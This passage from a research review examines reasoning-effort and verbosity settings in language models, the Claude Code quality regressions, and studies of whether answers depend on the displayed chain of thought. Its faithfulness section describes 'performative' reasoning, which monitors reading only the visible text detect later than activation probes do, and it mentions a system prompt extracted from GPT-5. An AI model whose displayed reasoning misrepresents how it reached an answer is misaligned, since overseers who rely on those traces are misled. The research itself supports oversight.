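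### De Varda and colleagues' replies

De Varda and colleagues answered Vankov and colleagues and two other critics in separate letters in 2026. They replied to Vankov and colleagues that trace length is linked to accuracy and follows several known sources of difficulty in arithmetic, such as the need to carry. As for the long traces on trivial sums, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* cites this reply for the view that models write more as problems get more complex, but from a very low starting point.

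Another critic, Y. Hu, objected that a trace might help the model produce its next tokens without faithfully representing the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can predict how much effort a problem takes people even if the trace isn't faithful. This seems right, since a trace can contain wrong steps and still be longer for harder problems. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is correct, and that the actual computation probably happens outside language.

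The remaining critic, Dujmović, compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave similarly without working the same way. De Varda and colleagues accepted that their evidence doesn't concern the algorithm, the steps a system takes to reach its answer. They placed the similarity at what cognitive scientists call the rational level, which concerns how a system should use limited resources given what the problem requires.

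### Why matching times don't show a shared mechanism

A clerk and a computer both take longer to sort a longer list. Their times would correlate almost perfectly across lists of different lengths, even if the clerk inserts each item into its place and the computer repeatedly merges sorted halves. Both times depend on the length of the list, so the correlation shows very little about how either one sorts.

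Harder problems can take more steps for both people and language models, even if they use different methods. Adding three numbers, for example, takes more steps than adding two under nearly any method. A correlation between human effort and trace length would therefore be strong evidence of a shared method only if other plausible methods predicted a different order of difficulty.

Even models that write no trace show a similar match with human response times. According to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, earlier research on logic problems found that the gap between a model's probabilities for its top two answers was larger on problems that people answered faster. A model can compute those probabilities in a single forward pass, so the match doesn't require anything like step-by-step thought.

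A better test of mechanism would use problems for which two methods lead to opposite predictions. Carrying in arithmetic comes closest in this literature, because a sum with a carry can have as many digits as a sum without one.

### The same comparison at three effort levels

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, by Hu and Wang, examines whether the match between trace length and human response time depends on the effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks: arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations such as who is taller than whom, and intuitive judgements about causes. For each model, task and effort level, they correlated the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of human response time.

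The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task, but hardly changed with effort. Their average over models and tasks was about 0.51 or 0.52 at each of the three effort levels. The correlation across the six task averages was 0.89 at every level.

Hu and Wang compared the effort levels using Bayes factors, which measure how well the hypothesis of a difference predicts the data relative to the hypothesis of no difference. The three comparisons gave values from 0.41 to 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as probable under the hypothesis of no difference. By convention, only a value below one third counts as even moderate evidence for that hypothesis. Hu and Wang acknowledge that their values are inconclusive, and each comes from only 12 pairs of correlations. They put more weight on how similar the averages are.

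They also made arithmetic problems harder in four ways, by using subtraction instead of addition, carrying, a third number, or a second digit. Across two formats, two models and three effort levels, the harder problems had longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. The exception was gpt-oss-20b at high effort, which wrote almost exactly as much for one-digit sums written in words as for two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues had found similarly little difference between one and two digits, but with numerals and the larger model.

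The 47 out of 48 result overstates the evidence. Effort barely changed the traces on arithmetic, so the 48 comparisons are nearly the same 16 counted three times, once at each effort level. Adding a third number or a second digit to a problem also gives the model more to copy, which lengthens the trace even if the calculation is no harder for the model.

The results for carrying are more persuasive. People were reliably slower on sums with a carry when the sums were in numerals, but not when they were in words. At every effort level, gpt-oss-120b wrote significantly longer traces for numeral sums with a carry than for those without. For sums in words, carrying made no significant difference to trace length in the two models combined. A general tendency to be wordy wouldn't produce this pattern. A model could produce it if it had learned in training to write an extra line for sums with a carry,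 but that habit would still be a response to the extra work that carrying requires.

### Effort as a ceiling

Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting limits the length of the trace, while training determines how the model distributes tokens among problems. Their main evidence is that average trace length on arithmetic was about the same at low and high effort (a ratio of about 1.0). On that view, the trace for a short sum never reaches the limit, so raising the limit doesn't make it longer.

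Before running the comparison, they noted that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if effort failed to change trace length, because nothing would have been varied. This undermines part of the conclusion, since effort did not change trace length on arithmetic, which supplied two of the six tasks and four of the 12 pairs behind each Bayes factor. Effort changed length more on the consistency and relational tasks, but the changes were still small compared with the differences between tasks. The unchanged correlations are therefore weak evidence about arithmetic and only somewhat stronger evidence about the other tasks.

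Where effort does change length, an unchanged correlation doesn't favour a ceiling. Let N be the length that the model would write without any restriction. Under a ceiling, a level with limit B gives a length of min(N, B). Under a multiplier, a level with factor k gives kN. Three imaginary problems show how these differ if the traces at high effort are unrestricted:

| High effort | Low effort, ceiling of 500 | Low effort, multiplier of ¼ |
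|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 40 | 10 |
| 400 tokens | 400 | 100 |
| 4,000 tokens | 500 | 1,000 |

Suppose people take 2, 20 and 200 seconds on these problems. At high effort, the correlation between the logarithms of these times and of the trace lengths is exactly 1. The multiplier leaves it at 1, because log(kN) = log k + log N, and adding a constant to every value doesn't affect a correlation. The ceiling lowers it to about 0.90 by shortening the longest trace. If the setting acts as a multiplier, the correlations should therefore be nearly identical at every effort level. A ceiling that the traces rarely reach would also give nearly identical correlations, but it would have almost no effect on the traces.

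Carlon and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the same two gpt-oss models, using MMLU-Pro and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. They note that none of the effort settings specifies a target length. They cut each high-effort trace to the length of a finished low-effort or medium-effort trace for the same question, then compared the answers the model gave from each. Accuracy was 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points higher with the finished traces.

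Low-effort traces had often reached a conclusion while high-effort ones were still going. If low effort were simply high effort with a limit, the two traces would usually be alike up to that limit and lead to similar answers. When Carlon and colleagues compared traces at 512 tokens, most of the low-effort advantage in accuracy came from questions on which only the lower-effort trace had finished. Where neither had finished, the differences in accuracy were small and favored neither effort level consistently.

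The text also differed from early on. Traces at lower effort contained more digits and operators and fewer signs of considering another strategy, and a classifier identified the effort level from the first 64 tokens with 0.70 accuracy. A limit hundreds of tokens away can't by itself change how a trace begins. A model could learn to adjust its text to an expected limit, but then the setting would do more than cap the length.

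Stating a token limit in the prompt doesn't enforce it either. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B how many tokens it had, from 512 to 16,384. Over that range, the median trace on GPQA Diamond grew only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925, and 1.9% of traces stayed within the 512-token limit. The prompt, which also asked for concision, made traces 12 to 17% shorter than usual, but changing the stated limit had little effect.

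### Effort as a multiplier

Sun and colleagues describe effort as a fixed multiplier because models used more tokens at higher effort even on tasks they solved at every level. If effort only set a ceiling on length, a trace that finished well below the ceiling at low effort should be about as long at high effort.

The factor by which a higher effort setting raises cost depends on the work. From low to xhigh, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose 2.5-fold on Terminal-Bench and about 4.5-fold on the original SWE-Bench Pro. These averages don't show whether costs rose in the same proportion on every task or mainly on the longest ones.

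The difference in tasks probably explains much of the conflict with Hu and Wang. Many software repairs are easy in that the model always solves them, yet they still take thousands of tokens. A two-digit sum takes a few dozen, and the model may have little to add once it has written the result. A length penalty in training would encourage this pattern even without a ceiling on length, because it makes longer traces worthwhile only where they improve the answer.

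Model family may also matter, since none of the eight models Sun and colleagues tested was a gpt-oss model. It can't be the whole explanation, because Carlon and colleagues found that effort clearly affects when gpt-oss models finish on harder questions. Still, Raindrop's small test suggests that models do differ. On its easy maths problems, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 2.4 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest effort level as at low, while Hu and Wang found a ratio of 1.0 on arithmetic. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because Raindrop's problems were harder than two-digit sums.

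Decoding, the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities, is a less likely cause of the conflict. Hu and Wang always took the most probable token, which gives one trace per problem, while Sun and colleagues mostly used the providers' default random sampling. A single trace can be unusually long or short, but that should largely average out over 84 sums in each format. Decoding would explain the conflict only if effort mainly affected the less probable tokens, for instance by making a second check more likely without making it the most probable choice.

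Agent loops enlarge the effect of effort on cost, since extra calls can multiply the bill even if the reasoning within each call hardly changes. But escalation also saved money on AIME and GPQA, where each attempt is a single response, so high effort almost certainly cost more than low effort there too.

### An experiment that would decide

Settling the disagreement requires problems whose number of steps is known in advance. *Critical Thinking* (2025) uses tasks that amount to tracking the state of a simple machine, and looks for the reasoning length at which a model is most likely to be correct. That length increased with the number of steps the machine takes, but not with the number of states it can be in. If the task is to follow five cups as they are rearranged, for example, the best reasoning length should depend more on the number of rearrangements than on the number of possible orders,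 which is 120.

Researchers could test gpt-oss-120b and several of Sun and colleagues' models on versions of the cup problem with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 relevant rearrangements. They could keep the questions the same length by adding moves of other cups that don't affect the answer. Each model would attempt each problem many times at every effort level, with both decoding methods and an output limit far above the length of any normal trace.

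The result to plot is the ratio of high-effort to low-effort trace length at each number of steps. If effort multiplies trace length, the ratio should be the same throughout. If effort sets a ceiling, the ratio should be 1 until low-effort traces reach the limit, after which those traces should bunch at nearly the same length. If effort affects how readily the model stops, the ratio might rise gradually with no bunching. Repeating the problems in an agent loop, where the model moves the cups through an outside program, would show how much the loop adds.

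The same traces could help to separate the length a problem requires from the length that comes from habit. Researchers could stop each trace at many points, as Carlon and colleagues did, to find how many tokens the model needs before its answer becomes reliable, and count the rest as surplus. They could then reword easy problems to look hard. Models have already produced long, unnecessary calculations for trivial questions worded to resemble famous paradoxes, so some of the surplus probably depends on how hard a problem looks. If rewording changed the surplus but not the number of tokens needed, that part of the length would be habit.

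## Verbosity and where the thinking takes place

A developer can ask for a longer or shorter answer without changing the effort setting. When a model finishes thinking before it starts its answer, this often changes little more than how much the user has to read. But answer length does affect the model's thinking when it has no separate reasoning trace, and it can also do so when the model works through a long task with external tools.

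### How the setting works

OpenAI's verbosity setting accepts "low", "medium" and "high", with medium as the default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes it as a hint to the model and suggests low for interfaces with little prose and high for teaching, audits and handing work to someone else. According to OpenAI's help pages, the setting influences the level of detail but sets no hard limit. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* notes that low verbosity produces shorter answers on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4.

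The best clue to how the setting reaches the model is a leaked prompt that Willison (2025) suspected was accurate but couldn't confirm. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* reproduces the text, which another user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted from GPT-5. The text sets "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1, the minimum needed to satisfy the request, to 10, the greatest possible detail. This number applies to "the final answer (not analysis)", and developers and users can override it. A separate line sets "Juice", which some outsiders believe controls effort, to 64.

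In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one post makes a similar claim about GPT-5.1. It gives the verbosity values as 1 for low, 2 for medium and 5 for high, and the juice values as 0, 16, 64 and 256 for none, low, medium and high effort. These numbers are unconfirmed too. If they are right, the two settings are adjacent lines in one prompt, and the model could only have learned from training which part of its output each line controls.

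OpenAI's more recent advice, *Using GPT-6.2*, relies on ordinary instructions and doesn't mention the verbosity setting. It explains that GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default than earlier models and advises developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise".

### The argument that verbosity is only style

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide tells developers to treat the length of the final answer "as separate from reasoning quality". The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

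1. The thinking happens in the trace.
2. The verbosity setting affects only the text written after the trace.
3. Therefore, the verbosity setting can't affect the thinking.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. They are probably nearly true for a single maths question at high effort. The model works out the answer in its trace, and the length of the reply it then writes doesn't change that answer.

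Even in this simple case, the verbosity setting could affect the reasoning trace. If the leaked prompt is accurate, the verbosity line comes before the trace, so every token of the trace can depend on it. The words "not analysis" seem intended to keep a request for a short answer from also shortening the reasoning. A developer could test whether this works by fixing the effort level, changing the verbosity and comparing the reasoning-token counts.

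The reasoning trace can also affect the answer's style. OpenAI says that on longer tasks, GPT-6.2 can carry shorthand from its reasoning into the final answer. The company suggests telling the model to write the answer from scratch for its reader.

### When the answer is the only place to work

With reasoning off, a model starts its answer immediately, so any intermediate step it writes has to appear in that answer. Asked for 17 × 24 + 38 × 12, it can write 408, then 456, then 864. If it must reply with the number alone, it has to produce 864 without first writing either product. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude without thinking squeezes intermediate work into the response or skips it. With reasoning off, a request for brevity therefore removes some of the sequential computation that extra tokens provide.

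In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) came across an example while testing how models handle conflicting instructions. Each of the 427 tasks in the coding part of their benchmark combines a short Python problem with 12 style instructions, each with a priority number. One instruction might ask for two-space indentation at priority 7 and another for tabs at priority 3. The lower number wins, so the model should use tabs. A task contains about ten such conflicts on average and six winning instructions. The model passes only if its code works and follows every winning instruction.

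This is much easier if the model lists the winner of each conflict before writing any code. Otherwise, it has to resolve the conflicts while also choosing variable names and indentation.

GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning off and 60.9% at high effort, improving with each increase in effort. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead did worse at low effort than with thinking off, then recovered at medium and high. Zhang and colleagues examined the responses and found that, with thinking off, Claude resolved each conflict in its visible answer before writing the code. At low effort, this reasoning moved from the answer to the trace.

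When thinking was turned off, these models still reasoned, but in the visible text. One explanation for the drop is that the low-effort trace contained less reasoning than the visible text it replaced. Another is that two settings changed at once. Claude's effort level applies to the whole response even when thinking is off, and these models default to high. If the researchers kept that default when they turned thinking off, the move to low effort turned thinking on and also lowered the effort level from high to low.

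Asking Claude for only code, with thinking still off, would show how much the visible working mattered. If its accuracy fell towards GPT-5.4's 15.5%, that accuracy had depended on the visible text, but if it hardly changed, the text was mostly commentary. The size of the drop at low effort should also be interpreted cautiously, because scores on this benchmark are sensitive to wording. Changing the format of the priority numbers lowered GPT-5.4's score by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0. A similar change could explain a small drop, but not GPT-5.4's 45-point gain.

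A similar effect could explain why Sonnet 5 solved more Terminal-Bench tasks with thinking off than at low effort in Sun and colleagues' comparison. However, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 does better on most tasks with thinking on at low effort than with thinking off at a similar cost.

According to the same guide, Opus 5 occasionally writes its internal thinking markers into the visible reply when a developer turns the trace off, and a system prompt that tells it not to think makes this more common. The model seems to keep working through problems before answering, even without a separate place to do it.

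Developers have also deliberately used visible working. The Decoder reported that, for GPT-5 at minimal effort, OpenAI recommended prompts that make the answer begin with a brief rationale. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes adding long reasoning traces to the training examples for the chat versions of a family of small Mistral models, which have no separate reasoning mode. Scores on science and maths benchmarks rose, but the models also began to produce excessive reflection, monologue and backtracking in their answers, which the developers considered unnatural for a chat model. In a model like this, an apparent change in style can also affect how well it solves problems. The traces may have taught the models new methods as well as longer answers, so the gains can't be attributed to length alone.

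*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) comes closer to isolating length by comparing longer and shorter solutions that follow the same plan. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, longer solutions did better for two small models that wrote no separate reasoning trace. The effect was +0.079 for Mistral 7B and +0.046 for Qwen3-0.6B with thinking off, where zero means that length made no difference. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the effect for models of this kind was +0.004, indistinguishable from zero. Extra length may help only when the model can carry out the steps it writes.

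This exception now applies to fewer of the leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn reasoning off, and Anthropic says thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Some cheaper models still let users turn reasoning off, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Text between tool calls

The premise that verbosity affects only text written after the trace holds only if a response has one trace followed by one answer. An agent thinks, perhaps writes a message, calls an outside program, reads the result and thinks again. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for example, can produce visible text before and between stretches of reasoning. Later thinking can draw on these messages, so a setting that shortens them also changes the input to that thinking.

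These messages can contain some of the model's planning. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* says that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write plans and progress updates around its tool calls. Its sample prompt includes an instruction to write a structured plan of each logical step before the first call. This plan may affect every call that follows. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used the verbosity setting to keep GPT-5's status messages short and separately asked for detailed code.

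Suppose an agent is investigating a failed payment. After reading three files, it could write "The server is fine; the client retries before the first request has finished" or just "Checking the next file". If the agent later loses its reasoning trace, it will have to find the cause again unless it wrote the first message.

How much this matters depends on what the software keeps. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 kept the visible text from earlier turns but not the reasoning, so the visible text was the only written record of the model's conclusions. GPT-5.6 also keeps the earlier reasoning, so short messages lose less information. From GPT-6.2 onwards, however, OpenAI's software drops stored reasoning after certain edits to the conversation or changes of model, and the company warns that answers can then get worse and the model may use tokens repeating its work. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6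 Astra scored far higher when the software preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations than when it kept only the model's saved notes.

Anthropic found an early sign that where a model thinks can matter in agent work. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which let the model stop and write down a thought mid-task. On a simulated airline help desk, the tool combined with a prompt containing examples of good reasoning did significantly better than the model's built-in thinking mode. Without those examples, the tool did about as well as the thinking mode. Much of the improvement therefore came from the prompt, and the comparison can't show that thinking between steps is better in itself.

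The effort setting also affects the text around tool calls. According to Anthropic, Claude at lower levels tends to act without a preamble and confirm completion tersely, while at higher levels it may explain its plan first and write fuller code comments. An agent's visible text may therefore differ when its effort levels are compared, just as a change in verbosity can affect later reasoning.

### Three changes to Claude Code

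In March and April 2026, Anthropic changed effort and brevity in Claude Code, its programming agent, and users then complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Dates in effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
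| Fault that repeatedly deleted earlier thinking | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users disagreed about the trade-off. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort menu, but most people stayed on medium. The company eventually restored high as the default. Opus 4.7 launched with xhigh as its default.

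The deletion fault came from a change meant to save money. If a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old thinking once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn and keep only the most recent block. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. If Anthropic's diagnosis is right, the visible messages and edits didn't make up for the missing thinking. That supports part of the mere-style argument, since much of what the model needed was in the trace.

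Anthropic instructed Claude to write less: to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had tested the wording for several weeks without seeing a decline. Later, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic then withdrew the instruction and concluded that, in combination with other prompt changes, it had damaged coding quality.

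This is evidence that brevity can be harmful, because the instruction didn't change the effort setting. Removing one line and keeping the rest of the prompt the same is also a much better comparison than counting complaints. But Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say whether 3% means percentage points or a proportion of the original score. It also doesn't report how many evaluations it ran. The more it ran, the more likely one would show a drop by chance, although the drop in both models makes chance less likely.

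The evaluation doesn't show why performance fell. The 25-word limit may have removed plans and findings that later steps needed, the 100-word limit may have cut useful content from final responses, or the model may have responded to both by shortening its hidden reasoning. Testing the limits separately and recording the reasoning tokens would distinguish these explanations. Both were also strict word limits in a system prompt, which may affect a model differently from OpenAI's low verbosity setting.

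Users' experiences are harder still to interpret. The effort change and the deletion fault overlapped for 12 days. The brevity instruction overlapped with neither, but it arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7 and other changes to the prompt. All three also reached different groups of users at different times. Anthropic had announced the lower default effort in a message within the program, so some users may have been looking for a decline. Nobody randomly assigned users to different effort levels or reply lengths, so the effect of either can't be measured from their complaints.

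In the same post, Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as quite verbose and says this makes it "smarter on hard problems". The post gives no figures for this claim and doesn't distinguish the length of the reasoning trace from the length of the visible text.

### Testing verbosity at a fixed effort level

The direct way to test the mere-style argument is to change verbosity while holding effort fixed, then compare accuracy. Few published tests do this. One is *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025), which gave models the maths section of South Korea's university entrance exam. The researchers copied out all 46 questions within two hours of their release, so the models couldn't have seen them in training.

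In experiments with GPT-5, greater reasoning effort raised the score from 82.6 to 100, equivalent to going from 38 correct answers to all 46, and used four to five times as many tokens. Changing the verbosity made almost no difference, as we would expect from the mere-style argument for short maths problems, where the answer is a number and the model can do its reasoning in the trace.

The test is too small to rule out a modest effect. One question is worth 2.2 points on this scale, and a model that already scores 100 can't improve. If accuracy is around 80%, reliably detecting a difference of three percentage points takes roughly 2,800 independent attempts at each verbosity level, by the usual statistical standards. The exam also doesn't involve tool calls, where Anthropic's instruction seems to have done harm.

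A fuller experiment would test each verbosity level with reasoning off, at low effort and at high effort, on both single questions and agent tasks. If visible text helps mainly by giving the model space to reason, low verbosity should reduce accuracy most with reasoning off and hardly at all on single questions at high effort. In agent tasks, the loss should be larger when the software discards earlier reasoning. A similar loss in every condition would suggest another cause, such as short answers omitting content the grader required.

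### Longer answers and users' confidence

Users can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a longer answer is better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

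The harm is easy to express as a difference:

overconfidence = users' average confidence − share of answers that are correct

A wordier setting could make a product seem more reliable without changing its answers. In an invented example, a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and users give its answers an average 75% chance of being correct, so they are overconfident by five points. If longer explanations raise their confidence to 85% while the model still gets 70 right, their overconfidence triples to 15 points.

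Steyvers and colleagues partly fixed this problem by changing the explanations to express the model's own level of confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expressing uncertainty in an explanation can therefore help users in a way that extra length doesn't. The study didn't use OpenAI's verbosity setting, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown.

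A longer explanation is useful to someone who checks it. An accountant can follow a calculation line by line and find a wrong tax rate, which would be impossible if the model gave only the total, so OpenAI's suggestion of high verbosity for audits makes sense. The added detail justifies more confidence only after the accountant has checked it.

Length is a poor sign of quality in reasoning traces too. On the coding tasks with conflicting instructions, the median trace was about 1,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 and about 7,000 for Qwen3.5-397B, yet GPT-5.4 ranked first and the Qwen model ninth. Zhang and colleagues found that the wordier models drafted the code and then rechecked every instruction several times, adding thousands of tokens without changing the answer.

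Different models may differ in ability as well as wordiness, so it is useful that *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* compares traces that follow the same plan. Among all of Qwen3-4B's traces, longer ones were less often correct (correlation −0.252), because the model wrote more on problems it found hard. Among traces with the same plan, the effect of length on MATH-500 was only −0.005 for models that had learned to reason independently. A group of DeepSeek models showed a small benefit from length, +0.032 in one analysis. In every model family, however, passages that only elaborated or restated a point did not distinguish successful traces from unsuccessful ones.

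## Whether the answer depends on the displayed reasoning

A passage that only restates a point may contribute nothing to the answer, but the rest of the trace could still produce that answer. Researchers test whether the answer causally depends on the trace by editing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

Researchers need the raw trace to test whether editing the reasoning changes the answer. When a provider shows only a summary, editing that summary wouldn't affect the answer, because the model wrote the answer from the raw trace. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, or from models told to write their steps in the visible response.

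### Four edits to one calculation

Most of the tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. One of their questions describes an invented people, 30% of whom own a television. Of those owners, 24% have at least four. The model must pick the share of the whole population with at least four from 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. A correct trace has four steps:

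1. 30% own a television.
2. 24% of those own at least four.
3. 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072, or 7.2%.
4. The answer is 7.2%.

| Edit | If the answer changes | If the answer stays at 7.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace after step 2 | The model needed the later steps | The model can finish without writing them, though it may still use them when they are there |
| Change 24% to 20% in step 2 | The model used the wrong figure | The model ignored the step, or noticed the error and corrected it |
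| Paraphrase steps 1 to 3 | The exact wording mattered, or the paraphrase lost some of the meaning | The exact wording didn't matter, but the content still might |
| Remove step 2 | The model used step 2 | The model took the 24% from the question, or didn't need it |

When Lanham and colleagues made the second edit, the model calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%. Because 6% wasn't an option, it chose 4.67%, although the original answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no dependence on the reasoning, even though the error had changed the result of the calculation.

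When researchers insert an error into a model's reasoning and the answer stays the same, the result is especially hard to interpret. The model may have ignored the wrong step, or it may have used the reasoning closely, checking the step against the question and correcting it. Counting unchanged answers does not distinguish these cases.

The end of a reasoning trace usually states the answer, so paraphrasing the whole trace can give the answer away. Lanham and colleagues (2023) therefore reworded only the beginning and had the model write the rest. For the same reason, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) has the rewriting model preserve every detail but stop before the final answer. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, and replacing the trace with filler tokens didn't improve accuracy over answering without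 a trace. This suggests that the trace helped through its content rather than its exact wording or length.

The content of the reasoning mattered much more on some tasks than on others. When a 175-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning before answering, its answer changed less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

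On seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a larger model did. On addition problems, models relied more on their written reasoning when the sums were harder. Both results make sense if a model relies on written reasoning mainly when it can't get the answer without it.

### Answers that settle before the trace ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. They tried to predict the final answer from different points in reasoning traces by DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At each point, they used a probe to read the model's activations, a prompt to force the model to answer immediately, and a second language model, the monitor, to look for an answer in the text so far.

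On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that would be right for Python 2. Its prediction changed around the point where R1 wrote about the difference between the versions.

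The researchers measured this pattern by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A score near zero means the monitor's accuracy rose about as fast as the other method's. A high score means the monitor was catching up with the other method, which could already predict the answer.

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
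| R1, MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA Diamond (harder science) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The researchers instructed the monitor to give no answer rather than guess early, which probably widened the gap, but they used the same instructions for both benchmarks. They also trained the probes on MMLU questions and reused them on GPQA, where the probes were less accurate. The probes' lower accuracy can't explain the whole difference between easy and hard questions, because forced answering shows the same pattern without a probe.

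Some of the reasoning on hard questions was also performative. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident cut tokens by 68% on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence cut tokens by half and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

Reading an answer early with a probe doesn't prove that the model has settled on it. In the arithmetic experiments of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could read which digits to carry, but the answer the model gave when asked directly kept changing and usually became stable only near the end. This is a good objection to relying on probes alone, but it applies less to forced answering, which records what the model would say.

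*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested whether these early signals affect the answer by removing the direction in the activations that corresponds to the answer token. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, depending on the model and task. In the model with the 55% result, the effect peaked in the late layers, where the edit may only have stopped the model from outputting an answer it had already computed.

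Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence and made the model answer. Usually one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, raised the model's confidence far more than any other. It came 43 to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the benchmark, but only 13 to 23% through those of Google's Gemma 4.

They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025 problems, changing each by at most five:

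| Share of numbers altered | Answer survived, edits before the boundary | Answer survived, edits after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The results for edits before the boundary are good evidence that the answer depends on the displayed reasoning. The same text with its numbers intact always led to the original answer, so the loss came from the changed numbers.

The results for later edits are harder to interpret, because the model could still use the correct calculation up to the boundary. Even so, altering half the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, which doesn't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that later steps have little to no influence.

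The boundary can also be identified only in hindsight. If a check had exposed a mistake, the model would have changed its answer and the boundary would probably have come later, so the checks after it are mostly ones that found nothing. Such checks can still be useful, just as proofreading is useful even when it finds no errors.

Scalena and colleagues found that the length of this tail depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, but Scalena's group excluded traces for problems that the model could solve without reasoning, which removed many of the easy cases where performative reasoning is most likely.

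### Harder tasks and inserted errors

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how much a model's answer depends on its displayed reasoning as difficulty changes. They took a model's correct multi-step answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer, which they count as following the error.

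| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Errors in the displayed reasoning carried through to the answer more often on tasks where Gemma and Llama were less accurate to begin with. On multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number in the reasoning led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on school maths.

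Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to task difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of error. But in the hard arithmetic problems, the kind of error mattered a great deal. Misleading text, such as a confident false claim, led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time. The model can ignore a false claim and carry on calculating, whereas a changed number enters the next calculation.

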